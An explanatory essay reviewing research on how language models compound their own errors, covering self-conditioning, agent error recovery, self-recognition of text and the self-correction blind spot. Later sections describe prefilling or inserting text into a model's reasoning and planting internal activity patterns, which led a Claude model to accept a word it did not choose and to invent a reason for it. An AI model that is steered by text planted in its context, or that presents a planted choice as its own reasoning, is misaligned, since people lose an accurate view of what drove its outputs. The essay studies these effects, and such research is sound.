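$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

With *e* at 1% and *r* at 20%, this is about 95% for a task of any length. The chance that the text contains no errors still falls towards zero as the task gets longer, but a task may not require error-free text.

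A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* argued against LeCun that the probability of a wrong final answer can fall as the text gets longer, because a model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. A defender of LeCun responded with a different version of the argument, in which each token takes the text a little further from the human writing the model was trained on. In chess analysis, for example, a model may write that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model's training included no examples of how to continue from it. This version does not assume that errors are permanent. Whether it is right depends on how well models handle unfamiliar text, which can't be determined from the formula.

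In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents recover from their errors. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking or typing in a program, and reading the results. The researchers found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs, and the agents recovered from 725 of the errors without help. They recovered from 54.8% of errors in a set of desktop and browser tasks and 32.8% in a set of web tasks. Different models produced the two sets of runs, so the gap may not come from the tasks. In the desktop set, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the difference remained when the models were compared on the same tasks.

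When agents recovered, they took a median of two steps in the desktop set and three in the web set, but many errors remained until the end of the run, so a single recovery rate does not describe the results well. If 55% of errors disappear and the rest are permanent, the chance of success still decays exponentially, but more slowly. A 1% error rate per step would have the same effect as a rate of about 0.45% with no recovery, and the chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 64%.

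Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. Partial recovery may look no better than none because it requires at least two errors, and tasks with multiple errors may be harder. The study does not test whether an error makes the next one more likely. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. Agents may learn from the earlier correction, but the types of error they have already recovered from are probably also easier to recover from.

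### Older theories of accumulating errors

During training, a language model predicts each word from real text. When it generates text, it predicts each word from its own earlier words, which may contain mistakes unlike anything in the training data. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* and expected it to make errors accumulate quickly. To address it, they had the model generate text during training and rewarded it for the quality of the whole sequence.

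Researchers who train machines to imitate experts had described the same problem. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell showed that if a learner errs with probability *ε* in the situations an expert encounters, it can make up to about *T*²*ε* errors over *T* steps when acting on its own. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. The chance that the first error comes at step *t* is *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t*−1). In the worst case the learner is lost from then on, like a car that has left the road, and gets all the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore

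$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \le T^2\varepsilon$$

If each step has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, and every step after the first error is also wrong, a 100-step task will average about 4.9 wrong steps and a 200-step task about 18.8. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. If errors were independent, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes a way to avoid the quadratic growth. The learner acts on its own during training, and the expert demonstrates what to do in the situations the learner reaches. Errors then grow only in proportion to the length of the task, because the learner has practised recovering from its own mistakes.

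Later work showed that errors need not grow quadratically even without such practice. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, the measure of error that developers also use to train language models. If the model can represent the expert exactly and the maximum score for a whole task is fixed, longer tasks do not necessarily require more training data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that models that cannot represent the expert exactly can still avoid the growth in errors in principle, but that efficient training methods can reduce it only to a limited extent.

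Early language models showed little of the predicted accumulation of errors. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and had it continue four kinds of text: real articles, its own output, real articles with the words shuffled, and random words. If errors accumulated, the model should have continued real text much better than its own output, and the gap should have widened as the preceding text grew longer. On the main measures of quality and diversity, the gap was under 1% for preceding texts of 20 to 60 words. Even after shuffled text, the model produced fairly good prose.

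These measures compare the continuation's wording with real text and don't check whether its claims are true. A model can return to fluent English after a jumble of words and still repeat a false claim. Shuffling also had a larger effect than the model's own output, and the gap grew from 6% after 20 words to 10% after 60. The experiment therefore suggests that the model's own output was not distorted enough to matter for style, but it doesn't suggest that models can recover from every kind of error.

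### An experiment with rewritten histories

Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier errors raise a model's error rate, using a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. On each turn the user gives one word, and the model looks up the word's number, adds it to the running total and writes only the new total. If the user gives "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64) in that order, the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7.

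The researchers first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. The researchers measured this by checking whether the total changed by the right amount on each turn, so one wrong total did not make every later turn count as wrong.

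When the researchers tested each skill alone, the models made almost no errors looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers. Performance declined slowly when the models kept a running total of numbers that the user supplied directly. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in updating the total, especially while also looking up numbers.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They kept the number of turns and the format of the answers the same. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that length alone accounts for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, and this further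 drop is called the self-conditioning effect.

Larger models were better at handling long histories, but not at handling errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy also fell as the researchers added errors.

Sinha and colleagues relate this to in-context learning, the ability of models to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, such as how to do a task from a few correct examples. A history full of wrong totals is also a set of examples, and its most likely continuation may be another wrong total. Larger models are better at predicting likely continuations, which might explain why size does not help.

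This account fits over-reliance and does not require a source error. But the experiment does not test whether a source error is involved, because the researchers did not compare wrong totals in the model's turn with the same totals in the user's turn. They also planted the errors instead of using the model's own. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) adds that the experiment had no outside environment, whereas an agent's mistake can also leave behind a changed file or a sent message.

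### Why the first error comes no sooner

A simple example with invented numbers shows where self-conditioning appears in the results. Suppose that a model errs on 1% of steps until its first error and on 5% afterwards. The chance that it has made no error before step *t* is 0.99^(*t*−1), so the expected number of errors over 100 steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(0.05 - 0.04 \times 0.99^{t-1}\right) \approx 2.5$$

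Over 100 steps, a model with a constant 1% error rate would make 1.0 errors on average. It has the same 37% chance of a flawless run as the self-conditioning model, whose error rate rises only after an error. Self-conditioning therefore adds later errors but does not change how soon the first one occurs. Averaged over many runs, the self-conditioning model's error rate rises from 1% at the first step to 3.5% at the hundredth.

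The rise is steeper if every error adds to the rate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proposes a rough formula for this case, without fitting it to data. If the rate starts at *q* and each earlier error adds *c*, the average rate at step *t* is about

$$q(1+c)^{t-1}$$

If the chance of an error at each step starts at 1% (*q*) and rises by 2 percentage points (*c*) with each earlier error, the average error rate across runs reaches about 7% by step 100. There is still a 37% chance that a run has no errors in those 100 steps.

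More than half of Qwen3-32B's runs contained an error within 15 turns, so its average per-turn accuracy before the first error must have been about 95.5% or less. Self-conditioning cannot explain these first errors, because all the earlier turns were correct. The growing context may have contributed. The first turn is also easier than the rest because it only requires adding a number to zero, so near-perfect accuracy on it is weak evidence of accuracy on later turns.

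For the same reason, the length of task a model can complete without a mistake is a poor measure of self-conditioning. A model could improve greatly on that measure by making fewer first errors, even if an error still raised the rate of later ones just as much.

### Why reasoning models were unaffected

When Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

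They give two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results, may have led these models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or the models may be less influenced by earlier turns because the software deletes the reasoning from those turns. The researchers inspected the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. To get the total right without those answers, a model would have to add up all the numbers again from the user's messages. If the models did this, they avoided the errors by ignoring their earlier answers, which doesn't show that they could recognise which of those answers were wrong.

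The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because reasoning models differed from the others in both respects. Ordinary Gemma3 models asked to think step by step still self-conditioned when the history contained working as well as answers. But these models lacked the special training, and their earlier working stayed in the context, so this result fits both explanations. The planted working may also have affected the result, since the researchers had to generate it with a program.

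Reasoning also does not protect a model from errors within that reasoning. *FoE* (2026) describes errors in long reasoning as a forest, where the root of each tree is a wrong value or assumption and the branches are errors that reuse it. Correcting a root greatly reduced later errors, but correcting a branch usually failed to stop new ones. When models corrected themselves, they often changed the wording but kept the underlying mistake. In the running-sum experiment, by contrast, the planted errors were in earlier answers, and the models could start each calculation again.

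Sinha and colleagues also told models to check their previous total and recalculate it if necessary. This initially helped Gemma3 models that were thinking step by step. But the checks added so much text that the models ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

Trimming the history worked better. The researchers gave Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns, and it performed better the fewer turns they included. However, trimming both removes errors and shortens the context, so the improvement does not show how much harm the errors had done. Trimming is also safe only in tasks like this one, where the latest total contains all the information required from earlier turns. Taking a majority vote among several answers improved performance only slightly.

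### Repeated mistakes in agents

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated records of failed agent runs and counting failures in which an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that these made up about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (text-based household tasks).

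These percentages do not show how often an earlier error caused a later one. An agent may make the same mistake twice because it misunderstood the task both times, and nobody reran the tasks with the first mistake removed. The length of a run is also an unreliable guide, because long runs can contain more errors simply as a result of errors lengthening them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

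*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) provides more direct evidence about one kind of repetition, in which agents based on small models tended to repeat a command they had just seen fail. When the context showed the same command failing twice, the effect on the log-probability of repeating it grew by 3.33, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 28. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, so the agents seem to have copied the text of the command more than they used the information that it had failed. This resembles the pattern-matching explanation of self-conditioning, but it concerns repeating one particular mistake rather than making new ones.

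### Wrong values that models carry forward

An early error can also make later steps wrong without raising the rate of new errors, if each step uses the result of the previous one. Serval (2026) studied such a case in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, using Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. The model processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write a counter that increased by one, copy a code and a token, and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in the context, whether right or wrong.

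In 20 runs of 400 steps on each of two machines, the counter was never wrong. Serval then changed one of the model's earlier answers so that the counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and still had not corrected it 20 steps later. When a reminder of the last correct value came before each new message, the model returned to the correct count in all 20 runs, after a median of one step.

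Every counter after the planted error was wrong, but the model still added one correctly each time. By Sinha and colleagues' measure of turn accuracy, those steps would count as correct. The model had inherited an error and was not making new ones at a higher rate. Relying on the earlier number was not unreasonable, since the task required the model to carry the count forward. It could have checked by counting the messages, but nothing prompted it to.

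Irrelevant text could cause the first error. When Serval inserted unrelated text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines. After the first error, the count rarely became correct again, and on one machine 63% of the 8,000 lines had a wrong count. The same text had little measurable effect on the codes and sums.

Serval also tested reminders while the irrelevant text continued, in runs of 200 steps. The counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder and in none with an accurate reminder before every record. Neutral text of the same length did not help. A single reminder of the correct count just after the first error was much less reliable. In eight of the 15 runs that received one, the count stayed correct for at least five steps, but in four of those eight it later went wrong again. In five runs the count never became correct again, evidently because the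 model relied more on its own previous line than on the reminder.

Recognising duplicates became harder as the task went on, because the model had more codes to remember and some duplicates were further apart. In the runs without inserted text, the rate of first errors rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. To see whether earlier mistakes were responsible, Serval looked only at steps that followed an error-free history. The rate still rose, from 0.1% to about 1.3% on one machine, though the later figure comes from only five errors. A rising error rate alone therefore does not show self-conditioning.

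*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses both kinds of cause to explain errors in long reasoning. It models the error rate as rising steadily with the number of steps, even when the earlier steps are correct, because the language model becomes less able to use what it wrote earlier. It also reports that an error at one step raised the chance of an error at the next.

### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the rewritten-history experiment on the leading models of late 2026. Serval's model belongs to the same 2025 family that Sinha and colleagues tested. Results from other long tasks show that newer models still carry errors forward, but they don't show whether those errors make new ones more likely.

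*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested models on data analyses spanning many turns. Errors specific to long tasks, such as forgetting earlier information or using the wrong version of the data, accounted for 52% of the failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and up to 69% of those of the other models. In the largest group, the model did the current step correctly but started from a wrong earlier result. These are inherited errors, like the wrong counter in Serval's experiment.

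Models can also complete long chains of dependent steps without error. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model correctly computed an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data, through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on the results of earlier ones. With 99% accuracy per step and no recovery from errors, it would have had a 14% chance of finishing correctly. Because the run contained no mistakes, it cannot show how a model behaves after making one.

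## Whether a model can tell its own text from text supplied to it

The experiments on snowballing and self-conditioning show that models build on their earlier errors, but they don't show whether models mistake those errors for someone else's text. Ranjan and colleagues tested how well models can tell their own text from text supplied to them, using a reality-monitoring task designed for people.

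The experiment covered six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families, which anyone can download. As in the human version, a model received either a complete word pair, such as "sugar" and "sweet", and had to repeat the second word, or only a first word, such as "sandpaper", and had to supply the second. In a run shown in psychscanner's *Reality Monitoring Task*, a tutorial for the software behind the experiment, Gemma 3 12B answered "sandpaper" with "rough". The model also had to label the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own).

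When asked this question immediately, all six models identified all their own words, but some did worse on supplied words. Llama 3.3 70B identified 94% of the supplied words when it had to answer everything in one message and 100% when asked one question at a time. Gemma 3 12B identified only 48% when asked one question at a time.

The perfect score for a model's own words is weak evidence of self-recognition. The prompt contained either a blank or a second word, so the model could read the answer from it. A model that always answered "internal" would also have scored 100% on these words, and Gemma 3 12B gave that answer for 52% of the supplied words. Some mistakes happened because a model wrote a word of its own instead of repeating the supplied one, but this explains few of Gemma's errors in this version of the test. Gemma repeated 129 of 144 supplied words correctly and still called nearly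 half of those its own.

In the delayed test, each model first worked through 10 or 20 word pairs, filling in a missing second word in half of them. It then saw the first word of each pair again, one at a time, and had to judge whether the second word had been its own or supplied. The researchers ran every model 200 times in each condition. Without feedback, the models correctly identified 38% of their own words and 76% of the supplied ones.

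For a model, the delay only puts other text between the word and the question, as long as the word pairs stay in the context. But the model could not answer from the role markers alone, because it had repeated each supplied word, so the second word of every pair appeared in its own turn. It had to check whether the user's message also contained that word.

### A habit of answering "external"

The figures of 38% and 76% seem to show that models recognise supplied words better than their own. They could also result from a habit of answering "external". Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from a preference for one answer. Let *h* be the share of its own words that a model calls "internal", and *f* the share of supplied words that it wrongly calls "internal". Sensitivity (*d′*) and response bias (*c*) are then

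$$d' = z(h) - z(f), \qquad c = -\frac{z(h) + z(f)}{2}$$

where *z* turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. A *d′* of zero means that the model cannot tell the two kinds of word apart. A positive *c* means that it favours "external".

Here *h* is 0.385 and *f* is 0.237, which gives *z* values of −0.29 and −0.72. So *d′* is 0.42 and *c* is 0.51. With the same *d′* and no bias, the models would have correctly identified about 58% of each kind of word.

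The raw answers lead to the same conclusion. The models answered "external" for 61.5% of their own words and 76.3% of the supplied ones, or about 69% overall. A model that answered "external" at random 69% of the time would be right about 69% of supplied words and 31% of its own, the same 38-point gap as in the experiment. The only sign that the models could tell the words apart is that they answered "external" about 15 percentage points more often for supplied words than for their own.

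Most of that ability probably came from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. When Ranjan and colleagues calculated *d′* separately for each run, Llama averaged 2.01 after 10 word pairs and 1.62 after 20, while most models averaged close to zero. A standard correction for small samples limited even a perfect run to about 2.8 on the shorter test and 3.4 on the longer one. A version of Gemma 3 27B called all of its own words "external" in 376 of 400 runs. Changing the order of the two answer options did not measurably change accuracy.

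The researchers interpret the advantage for supplied words as support for the source-monitoring framework, which holds that memories of perceived events are more detailed. Response bias is a simpler explanation. If a model's *d′* is near zero, it has no advantage in recognising supplied words, so there is no advantage to explain by richer detail.

### What feedback changed

In half of the runs, each new message began with whether the model's previous answer had been correct. With this feedback, the models correctly identified 57% of their own words and 57% of the supplied ones. Overall accuracy was also 57% without feedback, so feedback removed the average preference for "external" but did not improve overall accuracy.

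This result is more surprising because the answers were already in the conversation before the test began. As the models worked through the word pairs, the feedback labeled each completed trial "perceived" or "imagined", which identified the source of every word.

Models responded differently to feedback. On the shorter test, Llama 3.3 70B improved to a *d′* of 2.28, while Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95. A negative *d′* means that the answers still contain information about the source, but with the labels reversed. Gemma may have been repeating the last correct answer. In the word list shown in psychscanner's *Reality Monitoring Task with Feedback*, the two sources alternate so often that this strategy would give the right answer on only two of the nine remaining questions. However, the paper describes the order as randomised, so the experiment may not have had this pattern.

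### The same word pairs with people

People who did a similar task with the same materials also mistook their own words for supplied ones more often than the reverse. People are usually well above chance in such tasks, though far from perfect. Most of the models showed the same bias but were less accurate than this. Ranjan and colleagues treat the comparison as qualitative because the designs and numbers of trials differed.

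People are more likely to make this mistake when the two words are closely related, because the second word then comes to mind easily and leaves little trace of mental effort. For the models, relatedness had almost no effect on accuracy. It could have served as a clue, because they rated their own completions as more closely related to the first word than the supplied ones, by an average of 12.8 points on a 100-point scale.

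Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy for both people and models. People were as sure of their wrong answers about imagined words as of their right ones. In the delayed test, the models' average confidence differed by only 0.001 points on a 6-point scale between right and wrong answers.

These tests measure errors about sources. None of them has a model rate how likely some events are, imagine a few of them, and then rate them all again, so they cannot show whether imagining an event would raise a model's confidence that it happened.

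### Whether the words were still in the context

A limit on context length could have made the delayed test impossible. The researchers ran the models in Ollama, a program for using language models on one's own computer, and kept the default maximum context length. According to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, Ollama deletes the oldest messages without a visible warning when a conversation exceeds the limit. In this experiment, the oldest messages contained the word pairs.

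Ollama's default context length is uncertain. Its help pages give 4,096 tokens, but its *Context length* page gives values from about 4,000 to 256,000, depending on the computer's graphics memory. The lower limit may well have applied to at least some runs. The file name of one saved Gemma 3 12B run is dated 1 November 2025, and a user's log from three weeks earlier, in *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*, shows Ollama cutting a prompt to 4,096 tokens.

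Even at that limit, the 38% and 76% results are probably sound, because they come from runs without feedback, whose 40 short exchanges should all fit. Feedback adds roughly 100 tokens to each exchange, so the runs with feedback may have lost some of the word pairs. Llama 4's accuracy fell sharply as the test went on in these runs, whereas it rose in the runs without feedback. Deleted word pairs would produce this pattern, but difficulty using a longer context might also produce it.

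A more capable model can do the task when it has a high enough token limit. In a demonstration with feedback in the psychscanner tutorial, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judged all ten sources correctly with a limit of 131,072 tokens. This was one run, but random guessing would produce a perfect score only about once in a thousand runs.

### Greater certainty when reading its own text

A model may also respond differently to its own text when nobody asks who wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for this implicit recognition in a model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities for the next token:

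$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

where *p_v* is the probability of token *v*. Entropy is zero when one token is certain. It is 0.69 when a model gives "No" a probability of 0.55 and "Yes" 0.45, and 0.06 when the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

Five post-trained models, which had further training as assistants after learning to predict text, answered the same 20 prompts. Each model then read all the answers while the researchers measured its entropy at every token. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's answers had simply been more predictable, all five would have had their lowest entropy on those answers.

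For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was largest when the answers were in the model's turn. It remained when the answers were in the user's turn and when there was no chat format, so the role marker cannot be its only cause.

The base version of Llama, trained only to predict text, showed no such difference when it read the same answers. But the post-trained version had written the answers labelled as Llama's own, so this did not test whether a base model recognises its own text. OLMo 3 32B allowed a better test, because its developers release versions from several stages of training and the researchers could give each version its own text. The base version showed almost no difference between its own text and other models' text. After training on example answers, a difference appeared, but only for text in the model's turn. After training on preferences between answers, the difference appeared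 in every position, and reinforcement learning then widened it.

The effect also depended on model size, from essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters to 0.1 to 0.4 units of entropy in those with about 70 billion. All of these models are much less capable than the leading ones, and the study did not cover long tasks in which a model's own text alternates with documents and the output of other programs.

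Lower entropy does not have to mean that the model has identified itself as the author. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens that it considered likely, and reading likely tokens may itself make the model more certain. To test this, the researchers added one token at a time to a fixed text and measured how the entropy changed. The surprise *S* of a token with probability *p* is −ln *p*, and its average over tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities equals the entropy *H*. The change in entropy roughly followed a straight line:

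$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

In both base and post-trained models, entropy rose after a token that was more surprising than expected and fell after one that was less surprising. In the chat format, *β* was also strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. The researchers then pushed the part of Llama's internal activity that tracks surprise towards higher surprise. This raised the entropy, which shows that surprise is at least part of the cause.

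If the same mechanism operates when a model makes a mistake, it could help errors spread. Suppose a model writes a wrong "No" that it had given a probability of 0.55. The surprise of that token is 0.60, slightly below the expected 0.69, so the mistake should not make the model less certain. A planted error with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 and should make the model less certain. A model may therefore detect planted errors more easily than its own. *Reliability Scales Inversely* found lower uncertainty for unsupported claims that follow other unsupported claims, which would also fit this mechanism, although the paper measured uncertainty in the meaning of whole answers.

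Post-trained models also seem to settle on a topic before they begin to write. When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked for an interesting food 50 times, the post-trained model chose the same one much more often than the base model. They then began the model's answer with "Haggis is". The post-trained model's entropy was higher when these words followed the open request than when they followed a request to describe haggis. The same was true for all eight topics they tried, and the base model showed the reverse pattern.

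### Asking a model whether it wrote the words

Asvin G. and Lindsey also told Llama 3.1 70B to answer a question and then say whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. In five of the eight topics, the model reliably detected short prefills, giving the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

A transformer stores intermediate results for each token it reads and uses them in later steps. To find out what the verdict depended on, the researchers replaced the stored results for the open request about food with those for the request to describe haggis, leaving the visible text unchanged. The probability of "prefilled" then fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

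The same replacement could also make the model falsely report that its own answer was prefilled. When the model had freely chosen another food, it correctly reported no prefill, but it reported one after the researchers gave it the stored results for the haggis request. They produced this false report in all eight topics, though not at every point where they tried the replacement.

The replacement could change the verdict even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before the verdict. Llama therefore seems to compare the answer with its stored results for the question only when someone asks about a prefill. The comparison did not use the activity that tracks surprise. Applying only the part of the replacement that involved surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, while applying the rest had the full effect. The model's greater certainty when reading its own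 text is thus separate from its reports about who wrote that text.

The researchers describe the stored results as the model's intention. The model must have compared the answer with something more specific than the question, such as the food it would have chosen itself, because it detected a prefill about haggis when the request was to name an interesting food, which haggis fits. A simpler explanation is that the model checks whether the answer fits the question. That would account for the false reports, since an answer about pizza does not fit a request to describe haggis, but it would not explain how the model detected the haggis prefill.

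### Planting a trace of an earlier thought

An earlier Anthropic experiment, described in Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), tested whether a false trace of an intention could make a model accept someone else's word as its own. Lindsey prefilled a Claude model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread" in reply to a question about a sentence about a crooked painting. When he asked whether the model had meant to say the word, it usually called it an accident.

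He then repeated the test, but added the model's internal activity pattern for bread before the prefilled word appeared. The model now tended to accept the word as intended and could invent a reason for having chosen it. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have this effect, so a general disturbance does not explain the result.

This resembles the way people use traces of mental effort to recognise their own words, since Claude's answer depended on activity from before the word appeared as well as on the word itself. Both kinds of trace can mislead. People may fail to recognise a word as their own if it came to them easily. Claude claimed a word it had not chosen because the experimenter had planted a trace.

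The two traces also differ because mental effort leaves a record of how a person produced a word, while the planted pattern represented only the word's meaning. The pattern's presence before the word may have made "bread" seem relevant to the conversation without giving the model anything like a memory of choosing it. Neither kind of trace shows whether the word was correct, so a model could rightly conclude that it had intended its "No" about 9677 and still be wrong about the number.

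### Detecting inserted text and resisting it

A model can also return to its own view without noticing that someone has altered its text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models returned to their view separately from how often they noticed the change. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn.

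A model detected an insertion if it answered "not me" when the researchers asked whether any of the text was a prefill. It resisted an insertion if it moved away from the option that the inserted text favoured. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never said that unaltered text was not its own. When the insertion was in its reasoning, it detected 35% and resisted 49%.

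The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

| Place of the inserted text | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

The correlation between detection and resistance across models, places and directions of the inserted text was only 0.08, so a model that was good at detecting insertions was not noticeably more likely to resist them. But this correlation compares average rates, and detection and resistance can still be correlated on individual questions. The published figures imply that Opus 4.5 detected about half of the insertions in its reasoning that it resisted, but only about a fifth of those it followed.

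A model can resist supplied text without recognizing that it didn't write it. For example, a model that reliably prefers indie games may return to them no matter who wrote the argument for blockbusters. Detecting supplied text without resisting it is closer to over-reliance, though the model judged who wrote the text only after continuing it. The questions also had no correct answer, so these rates may not apply to factual errors.

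Detection depends heavily on how the researchers ask. The main test allowed no reasoning before the verdict, and with the most effective prompting Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. In a separate test with other conversations, the researchers replaced some of the assistant's messages and asked models only to continue. The models almost never mentioned the replacement, although several detected it at rates above chance when asked. A model that can recognise text it did not write may therefore not check for it unless asked.

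Some models also seem to judge authorship by the quality of the work. Wang and colleagues showed models records of attempts to fix software, some by the same model and some by others. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly all of the attempts, including most of its own successes, so its correct denials of other models' work are weak evidence that it can tell the difference. A model that treats success as a sign of authorship will tend to deny that its mistakes are its own, even when it readily built on them.

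## Whether a model corrects its own mistakes as readily as a user's

Even if a model can distinguish its own text from other text, it may not use that information when it writes. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, July 2025, revised 2026) tested this by placing the same errors in either the model's turn or the user's. The main test covered 14 open models that were either non-reasoning models or run with reasoning switched off.

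### The same error in two places

Tsui used three sets of questions. The easiest has 286 questions that need no working, such as 1 + 1, each with a wrong answer such as "The answer is 3". The second has 1,313 school maths problems, each with a worked solution in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. The third has 448 harder maths problems, with wrong solutions that language models had actually written.

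In one condition, the wrong text is a prefill at the start of the model's turn, and the model continues from there. In the other, it follows the question in the user's message, and the model replies. Tsui counted a correction whenever the model reached the right final answer. The self-correction blind spot is the share of this ability that a model loses when the error stands in its own turn:

$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{own})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{user})}$$

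If a model corrects 80% of the errors in the user's turn and 30% of the same errors in its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.30/0.80, or 62.5%. A model that corrected only 8% of the errors in the user's turn and 3% in its own would have the same blind spot, so the correction rates matter too.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models. The table gives their average correction rates and the blind spot calculated from each pair of averages.

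| Questions | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working needed | 91% | 50% | 45% |
| School maths | 88% | 18% | 79% |
| Harder maths | 62% | 20% | 68% |

Models differed greatly. On the easiest questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had an average blind spot of 41.4%. On the easiest questions, it corrected only 43% of the errors in its own turn, though it clearly could produce the right answers, since it corrected 99.7% of the errors in the user's turn.

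Models corrected far more of their mistakes when the mistakes were moved into the user's turn. This counts against the source-error explanation of snowballing, which is that models build on their mistakes because they take them for facts from the user. If that were the cause, moving the mistakes should not have helped. Models seem instead to over-rely on text because it is marked as their own.

### Role and turn position

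Tsui's test changes both the role and the position in the turn. The model has to begin a reply after a user's message, but after "The answer is 3" in its own turn, the answer may look finished, and the most likely next token may be the one that ends the turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate role from turn position, and makes no claim about authorship.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to separating them. They planted a wrong claim in a model's working, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and ended every conversation with the same request to check the reasoning. In some conditions, they first repeated the claim word for word in a user message, as a calculator's output, or in a system message labelled "memory". They tested 12 combinations of model and task, each on 30 problems where the model had not corrected the error when it wasn't asked to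 check.

On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the claim 17% of the time when it appeared only in the model's working, and 70% of the time when a system message repeated it as a memory. When the researchers kept the second copy in the same position but presented it as more of the model's own working, the rate was 23%. Repetition and position therefore explain little of the increase. In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of the outside sources produced a significant improvement.

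However, the meaning of the label seems to have mattered more than the role in this test. When the researchers kept the system message but replaced the label "memory" with a nonsense word, the rate fell to 30%. With plain brackets and no role, it was 33%.

Chen and colleagues also measure correction differently from Tsui. They count it as a failure when a model works out the right value without mentioning the wrong one, whereas Tsui counts it as a success. Qwen already reached the right final answer 77% of the time when the claim appeared only in its working, and none of the outside sources changed that figure significantly. They mainly made the model more likely to point out the error.

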